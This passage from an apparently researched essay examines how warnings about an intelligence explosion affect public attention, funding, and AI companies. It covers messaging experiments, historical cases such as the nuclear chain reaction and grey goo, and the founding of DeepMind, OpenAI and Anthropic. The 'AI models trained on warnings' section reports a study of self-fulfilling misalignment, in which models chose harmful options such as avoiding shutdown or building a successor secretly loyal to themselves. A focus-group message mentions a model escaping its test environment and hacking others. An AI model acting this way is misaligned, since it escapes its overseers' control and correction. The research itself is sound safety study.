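Some evidence still points the other way. The political scientists Smirnov and Hsieh, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), found that climate tweets contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases rose. If people pay less attention to a risk for long enough, they may also come to worry about it less. In research reported by CU Boulder (2020), the university's psychologists found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing.

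A severe crisis may even make people more sensitive to other dangers. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 percent were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 percent of those least affected. The survey can't show that the war caused the difference, because anxious people may report both a greater effect from the war and more worry about the weather.

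### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. All were American except half of the May participants, who were British.

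Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

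Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The warnings of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the warnings had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

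| Rating of present harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Effect in the June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, only the February rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The one sign of distraction, a fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The unweighted average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The June result alone is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distracting effect, but they could have missed a small one.

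Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even after reading about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Five headlines are a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. The questionnaire also asked everyone about present harms, which drew attention back to the subject the warnings might have displaced. If attention is the limited resource, as the pandemic studies suggest, this design would tend to hide a shift in attention away from present harms. The experiments also did not separate the idea of an intelligence explosion from other warnings of catastrophe. A reader who learns that AI systems may soon build their own successors might react differently from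 one who hears only that AI could end humanity.

Surveys of individuals also provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

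### Searches and grants after 2023

Records of searches and grants offer some evidence of how warnings affect public attention and funding, although they don't come from randomized experiments. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common in the months after that spring's warnings than in the months before, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell.

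Some organisations that work on present harms also received larger grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. The foundation also gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

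These figures are hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse in support. Crowding out is still possible, because ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, and funding might have grown even faster without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the money may reflect earlier priorities.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He believes that campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risks have often benefited from each other's efforts in policy debates, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

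The losses may also fall outside AI, for example on global health charities or efforts against climate change. They would then not appear in grants to AI ethics organisations or in ratings of AI's present harms.

### Distant and concrete warnings

Even if warnings of extinction do not distract people, they may not move them to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people take political action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

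Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method prevents people from giving every message a high score, but it measures only relative appeal. Even the lowest-ranked of the six themes might persuade people. The top theme might lead hardly anyone to act, because the survey recorded which messages people preferred rather than whether they signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly chosen one could lower its average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

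Trippenbach and colleagues work in campaigning and policy, and their message is useful to campaigners. Two of them are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another is at the campaign agency Blue State. They take the risk of extinction seriously. They hope anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe, but they admit this anger might produce only age limits on chatbots.

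One of their proposed explanations, that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, applies directly to an intelligence explosion. It may be why a scenario such as *AI 2027* can feel unrealistic even to readers who can follow each step. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about events unlike anything in their own lives. Psychologists have studied these tendencies in other contexts, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explain reactions to AI.

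Their data on Google searches support the same conclusion. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement and after an international safety summit in November 2023. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide that his family linked to a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time, so a concrete harm may have drawn some attention to the more distant risk of extinction.

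Campaigners may be able to combine warnings about present problems with warnings about future catastrophe. The message-testing firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most persuasive account began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and unrepresentative, but this order would also give listeners a reason to believe the warning about catastrophe.

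### Dates, fear and prior knowledge

People who warn of an intelligence explosion usually say that it could come soon. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether early dates alarm people. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran it in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. One group read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, another read 2030, and a third read 2060. A control group read no date.

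Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because participants found it more believable. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for measures such as retraining or a universal basic income. The experiment was about jobs and did not mention superintelligence, but advocates still have reason to doubt that a nearer date will automatically win more support. People might also react differently now, after two more years of progress.

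Alarm can also turn into fatalism, and someone who thinks nothing can prevent a disaster has no reason to support a law meant to prevent it. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening messages about existential risk from AI raised the perceived danger most. Hopeful messages raised support for regulation most, partly because they made people more confident that regulation would work. Frightening messages still increased support compared with no message, so fear did not make people give up in this case.

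Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements before and after a randomly assigned reading. One reading came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay about an intelligence explosion. Two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the readings significantly changed the experts' beliefs, but with about 28 people per reading, Field could have detected only a large effect. Just a tenth of the people he invited took part, and some may have already known the arguments.

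People new to the subject seem easier to persuade. In March 2026, 89 people completed the same survey before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them.

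The event included a two-sided conversation, so the audience did not hear only a warning. But there was no control group, the participants had chosen to come, and they answered immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether the change lasted, or whether the newcomers had learned something or gone along with the mood in the room.

Most of these studies rely on what people say. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on AI and work with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and also recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions, which are a stronger measure. A similar experiment could compare a warning about an intelligence explosion with a warning about present harms, and record which petitions people sign several weeks later.

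### AI models trained on warnings

AI companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including warnings, research papers and film plot summaries about AI that deceives people or seizes power. Some researchers fear that a model could learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the first controlled test of this idea. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. The models differed mainly in the text about AI that they received:

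- One model received ordinary web text.
- For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI and unflattering stories about other non-human minds. It flagged about 9 percent of the main training text.
- A third received ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1 percent of the total.
- A fourth received the same proportion of invented documents about AI systems that behave well.

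The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in the article scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook scenarios, which therefore show whether an effect extends to new situations.

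| Training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Existing writing about AI made the models choose the harmful action more often, by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding more documents about misbehaving AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model that guessed at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 percent aren't evidence of a strong inclination to misbehave. The large drop in harmful choices after training on well-behaved AI is more impressive.

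Before releasing a model, companies normally train it further on example conversations and preferred answers. After Tice and colleagues did the same and instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose harmful actions 34 percent of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9 percent of the time. The model trained on extra bad examples also chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. Some of the harm persisted in other versions that received the bad examples only late in training.

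The test is still very different from a leading AI system making real decisions. The models were small, the questions offered only two answers, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance. They also did not use the reinforcement learning that companies now rely on to train reasoning models.

The implications for writing about an intelligence explosion are even less clear. The filter removed news, fiction and research on many subjects, so nobody can tell how much of its effect came from any one of them. One test question does come from *AI 2027*, in which an AI called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The question asks the model to design its own successor and choose between loyalty to the developers' instructions and secret loyalty to its own values. A capable AI's choice could matter a great deal during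 an explosion. But training on text that affects this choice would not speed up AI research, so the experiment does not support the idea that people could cause an explosion merely by writing about it.

The results also give writers little reason to avoid the subject. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, many of which describe a system that considers a harmful action and then rejects it, worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Adding them only in the last 1 percent of training brought most of the benefit. Models trained on them scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability, a loss that Tice and colleagues think developers could reduce. AI companies can add such documents to their own training data without asking anyone to stop publishing warnings.

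## Historical cases of dangers dismissed, analysed or exaggerated

Experiments follow an audience for a few weeks at most, while a warning may take decades to prove right or wrong. Historical cases cover that longer period, though without a control group. Four are relevant to the intelligence explosion. A leading physicist dismissed nuclear energy a few years before it arrived. Other physicists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and ruled it out by calculation. The idea of "grey goo" frightened the public after specialists had moved on. AI researchers mostly left Good's argument alone for decades.

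### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said in a lecture that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". His laboratory had already shown that a nucleus could release a great deal of energy. But so few of the particles fired at atoms hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they produced.

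Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the lecture in a newspaper. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes his recollection that experts who declared things impossible had always irritated him. While crossing a street, he realised that if a neutron split a nucleus and the nucleus gave off two neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, and so on, without anyone firing more particles. Eighty doublings would split about as many nuclei as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

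Like Good's intelligence explosion, a chain reaction feeds itself, and it grows only if each event causes more than one further event. Szilard could name the quantity to measure, the number of neutrons released, but he did not yet know of an element that released enough.

Ord concludes that a confident dismissal by prominent experts is much weaker evidence than people suppose. This is a fair warning, but people remember wrong dismissals better than correct ones. Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of nuclear energy. Ord cites some evidence that Rutherford privately warned a minister that it might one day decide a war, and that he hoped to discourage others from pursuing it. If so, his dismissal backfired, because it prompted Szilard to think of the nuclear chain reaction.

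Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and transferred the patent to the British navy. He later said he had wanted to keep it secret because a novel by H. G. Wells had shown him what atomic weapons would mean. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how a patent was supposed to help, since patents usually make an idea more public. Her study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, did not settle what he intended. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), he may have wanted either secrecy or the military's attention, and the patent achieved neither.

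Before 1939 only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After news spread that German chemists had split uranium, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had the same idea within about a week. Szilard urged Fermi to keep quiet. Both men thought they were being conservative, but Fermi meant that scientists should play down an unproven possibility, while Szilard meant that they should assume it was real and take precautions. Ord noticed the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI developers thought the conservative assumption was slow progress and safety specialists thought it was fast progress.

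In March 1939 Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed not to publish. Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused to go along, and his refusal alone was enough to defeat the policy. In April his team published a measurement showing that uranium gives off enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject and set up a nuclear project.

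Later secrecy had mixed results. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered their mistake, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Yet Soviet physicists had published a correct measurement of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and apparently nobody who needed it noticed. The Soviets guessed that the United States was building a bomb when prominent physicists' names disappeared from the journals. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

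Szilard's most famous act was the letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits it with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace's study found that the letter led to a government committee, but that the committee did not appear to have caused the programme's later acceleration. Ord's figures support her finding, as they show that the American programme spent $15 million in its first three years of government support and about $1.8 billion in the next three. The physicist Mark Oliphant was partly responsible for the change. He flew over from Britain and found that the committee's head had filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists.

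Szilard was right about the technology but had much less influence on events than his reputation suggests. He was later glad that he had not begun looking for the chain reaction while in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first. Many American scientists worked on the bomb because they feared a German one, although in 1942 Germany gave up its effort to build one. Ord credits the atomic scientists with significant foresight and some notable successes, but describes them as "not obviously creating good effects overall".

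### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would heat the air far beyond any temperature previously reached on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei might then fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run the risk. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, did not believe it "from the first minute". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

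The physics can be set out in four steps:

1. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. The most productive reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, mostly as the motion of the fragments.
2. The fragments collide with nearby nuclei and electrons and heat them.
3. Hot electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.
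4. The burning can spread only if fusion heats each new region of air faster than the X-rays cool it.

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin made this comparison in a secret Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They divided the energy lost by the energy gained and called the result the safety factor. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming in one version that any two nuclei that touched would react. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

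The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, but no bomb could heat enough air to the temperatures where the safety factor was small. By the report's figures, a self-sustaining reaction would need a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to about 100 billion degrees would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the bomb in the first test split about one kilogram.

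The physicists who approved that test had to rely on theory. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion reactions, and its staff found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the data were wanted.

Wellerstein points out on his blog, Restricted Data, that the 1946 report ends less confidently than it begins. Its last page allows for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and recommends further work. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory published a fuller analysis that ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the sea. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful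 as the largest ever exploded.

Physicists could settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because the composition of air is known and does not change in response to what people do. The main unknown, how readily nitrogen fuses, also had an upper limit, so they could assume the worst and still get a reassuring answer. The same method does not work for an intelligence explosion. In the model that Ord derived from Jones's equation, setting λ, the return to adding researchers, at its maximum of 1 produces acceleration whenever β, the fishing-out effect, is below 1. Assuming the worst therefore cannot rule out an explosion, and a reassuring answer has to come from measuring λ and β.

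Ord has doubts even about the wartime calculation concerning the atmosphere. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people checking the danger wanted the bomb to work. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the atmosphere calculation should have been below 1 percent, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to justify being that confident. He suggests that a second group should have analysed the problem independently, and that a red team should have made the strongest case against going ahead.

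The comparison is inexact because the Castle Bravo figure was a best estimate, whereas the 1946 report used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But pessimistic assumptions cannot account for a process that nobody has thought of. The physicist Percy Bridgman worried about this before an underwater test in 1946, writing that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen under new conditions. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the argument for safety had been flimsy.

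German leaders heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control and getting no definite answer. According to Speer, Hitler was not pleased, but joked that he would not live to see scientists set the globe on fire.

### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the public to nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described tiny machines that would build products atom by atom. In his worst case, some of these machines could feed on living matter and keep doubling in number until they had turned life on Earth into mush, a scenario that became known as grey goo. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he had expected benefits such as a cure for cancer to dazzle people, and had wanted them to consider the dangers too.

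Bill Joy, a computer scientist and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience. He dated his alarm to a 1998 meeting with the inventor and futurist Kurzweil. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. According to Markoff (2000), Joy used the 20,000-word essay to challenge scientists and engineers to step back from the most dangerous advances. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

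In 2003, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to banner headlines about grey goo, as a scientist recalled in Physics World. That November, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on a workshop for their joint study of nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants thought the self-copying nanorobots feared in the grey goo scenario were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned about nanotubes and other tiny particles, which might harm health in unpredictable ways. The study's final report, in 2004, also concentrated on such particles and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals.

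Drexler also dismissed grey goo in 2004, but for another reason. He and Chris Phoenix had published a design for a desktop factory containing nanoscale parts. It could copy itself only by following instructions from an outside computer, so it could not replicate out of control. Nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed for a runaway machine, because such factories would be simpler and more efficient. Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", though he told the BBC that it was "well within the realm of physical law" (Rincon, 2004, *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*).

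If Drexler was right, many scientists at the workshop had reached a reassuring conclusion for a bad reason. He blamed this partly on the fear of grey goo. As nanotechnology came to mean a wide range of almost unrelated research, scientists in those fields wanted to distance themselves from that fear, and some denied that his machines could work. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe only the benefits. But he regretted using a name as catchy as "grey goo", and wished he had described the factories sooner, so that people would have pictured something like a desktop printer instead of a swarm.

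People who publicise a worst case may be describing a technology that researchers have already moved away from. Drexler wrote that researchers had begun to discard the idea of small self-copying machines more than a decade before he was writing, well before Joy's essay and the headlines about the Prince. The public still pictured those machines. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can also go out of date. *AI 2027* kept its title while the forecasts behind it moved back and forth.

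It is harder to say how much damage the scare did. Drexler believes it hindered research and diverted attention from deliberate uses of nanotechnology, especially new weapons. But he had a personal stake in molecular manufacturing and gave no figures for lost money or abandoned projects. The scare did not stop the Royal Society from examining the particles that worried its experts, and it may have helped create interest in the inquiry. Nordmann's criticism of speculative ethics also grew out of debates about nanotechnology, and it leaves unanswered the same question of what else people would have done with their attention.

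### AI research from 1965 to 2014

For decades after 1965, AI researchers mostly neither developed Good's argument nor tried to refute it. Solomonoff and Vinge wrote about it, as did futurists such as Moravec and Kurzweil, and in 2010 Chalmers published a full philosophical analysis of it. By then the idea had become popular enough for the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to respond.

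The president of the AAAI set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. Moral Machines' *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all leading figures in machine learning or robotics. One of its three working groups considered the pace of progress and the fear of losing control of AI. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control.

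The working group's recommendations did not fit together well. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish its possible forms, and estimate how likely each was. The group also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. But members who still wanted a definition and an estimate had little basis for reassuring anyone. Horvitz and Selman's interim report gives no argument that radical outcomes were unlikely.

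The panel did not generally object to preparing for dangers that had not yet appeared. Another working group imagined malicious software that could learn about its victims over long periods and then secretly act against them. No criminal had yet tried this, but the group recommended research on defences. The members evidently found this danger plausible and an intelligence explosion implausible.

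Their main reason seems to have been the slow pace of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for its symbolism, but stressed that the biologists had faced rapid advances and had recently paused some of their research, whereas AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings came from outside the field, and members found them too alarmist.

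Selman wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machines were finally beginning to recognise their surroundings. Slow progress had been a reasonable basis for expecting human-level AI to be far away, but a poor one for doubting that an explosion would follow. Researchers seem to have changed their minds because the technology improved, without anyone having tested whether human-level AI would lead to an explosion.

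Meanwhile, others had taken up the subject. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their organisation, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Much of the discussion took place on blogs, on internet forums and in popular books until Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

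Academics probably made the debate worse by avoiding it. People who join an institute devoted to preventing a catastrophe already tend to believe in it, and academic critics had little reason to read its blogs. Jones's equation dates from 1995, so economists could have asked soon afterwards whether λ was larger than β. Thorstad's detailed criticism appeared in 2024, 59 years after Good's essay. But academic attention would not have guaranteed better work, since many of the papers that Bareis and colleagues criticised for vagueness had passed peer review.

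Researchers who stayed away from the subject were partly justified. In 2009 there was no AI-driven acceleration to measure, and Thorstad suggests that safety methods designed for the systems of the time might have been useless for language models. The field had also already lost funding and trust by promising too much. These were good reasons not to start a large safety programme or a publicity campaign, but much weaker reasons to neglect definitions and models, which a dozen philosophers and economists could have worked on at little expense.

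The idea of an intelligence explosion stayed in public view even though AI researchers avoided it. Horvitz and Selman themselves noted a growing fascination with radical outcomes among non-experts. By avoiding the subject, researchers gave up most of their influence over how others framed it.

### Comparing the cases

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often warnings come true. One of the three dangers with a known outcome, the nuclear chain reaction, proved real. Even if the three were a random sample of all past warnings, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

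These cases were not drawn at random, either. People still discuss Szilard because he was right and grey goo because it became an embarrassment. Suppose experts issued 100 warnings and five were correct. If books describe four of the correct warnings and four of the false ones, half of the warnings a reader knows about will have come true, ten times the real share. No history can include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. The cases also overlap, since Teller took part in both nuclear disputes and Kurzweil in the debates about nanotechnology and AI.

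It is not even clear what counts as success. Szilard predicted the bomb correctly but failed to keep the chain reaction secret. Drexler's scenario may never happen, yet he thinks he was right to raise it. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the atomic bomb as a model and recommends also studying less dramatic technologies, such as semiconductors, which many companies improved in many small steps.

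The cases are more useful for showing which features of a danger make it easier to assess.

| | Chain reaction | Burning atmosphere | Grey goo | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for runaway growth | Each fission causes more than one other | Air gains heat faster than it loses it | Machines copy themselves without outside control | Returns parameter stays above 1 |
| Can people's choices change the condition? | Yes, through the material and design | Hardly at all | Yes, through design | Yes, through design, chips and laws |
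| Reason to build it | A decisive weapon | None | Little, if controlled factories work better | Profit and a lead over rivals |
| Who could check the claim | Any good laboratory, until secrecy began | A few scientists with security clearance | Nobody directly, since no such machine existed | Mainly AI companies |

Critics of the intelligence explosion would most like it to follow the case of grey goo, a frightening idea that lost its force once someone examined it. But Drexler set grey goo aside mainly on the grounds that nobody would want to build a runaway machine. AI companies do want AI that can improve AI, and they already use it to do so. A closer equivalent to Drexler's desktop factory would be an AI system that speeds up research while people keep control of each new generation. Such a system would have to be nearly as fast and cheap as an uncontrolled one, or competitors would have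 a reason to choose the uncontrolled one.

Rivalry and secrecy make AI more like the atomic bomb. Anthropic withheld parts of METR's assessment because they might help competitors, and outsiders now have to draw conclusions from what companies publish, much as Soviet physicists did from the names missing from journals. Unlike the bomb's developers, AI companies want customers as well as an advantage over rivals, and they are not working during a world war.

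In 1933 Szilard knew that a chain reaction required each absorbed neutron to release more than one new neutron on average, but he did not know whether any element met that condition. Researchers who study feedback in AI are in a similar position, except that the strength of the feedback can change as the technology and the supply of chips change. The comparison does not imply that they will find the feedback strong enough to sustain itself, since most elements cannot sustain a chain reaction.

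## What public attention did in companies and governments

Szilard warned about the atomic bomb and also helped to bring it about. Critics say that people who warned of an intelligence explosion similarly attracted money and talent to the technology they feared. Defenders reply that companies and governments would have taken fewer precautions without the warnings. Both may be right, but much of the evidence is too weak to show that the warnings caused either effect. Some of it is only what founders and officials said about their motives, and some shows only that a warning came before other events.

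### The founding of three companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build human-level AI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. To find money, he and Hassabis went to that year's Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, hoping to meet Peter Thiel, an investor who supported the institute. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first large backers. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype and had come to fear superintelligence after reading Yudkowsky.

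This is fairly good evidence of causation, because people concerned about an intelligence explosion organised the meeting and supplied some of the money. It does not show that DeepMind would have failed without them, although few other investors at the time took human-level AI seriously.

OpenAI's founding is better documented. In February 2015 Sam Altman praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. Because Altman's email was written at the time and became public only through later litigation, it is better evidence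 of motive than a founder's recollections.

In a second email, from January 2016, OpenAI's research director Ilya Sutskever discussed a blog post by Scott Alexander about what would happen in a fast takeoff if everyone could copy the most advanced AI. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to its goal. The company did become more secretive, though commercial competition would have given it a reason to do so anyway.

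In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he was writing about one of his company's fiercest critics and may have enjoyed the irony of giving him credit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI with several colleagues at the end of 2020. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that they wanted to build AI carefully, publish their safety methods and press competitors to match them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei gave a more technical account of the founding. He and his future co-founders had noticed in 2019 and 2020 that AI kept improving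 at all kinds of mental tasks as they added computing power and data. That observation does not depend on Good's argument, and others would probably have made it soon.

Much of the progress in AI also had other causes. Google set up its own deep-learning team in 2011, and large technology companies began to invest heavily after neural networks won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Fear of an intelligence explosion therefore probably had more effect on who built advanced AI, and perhaps on how soon, than on whether anyone built it. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how much this fear sped up development.

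### Why an expected lead makes rivals hurry

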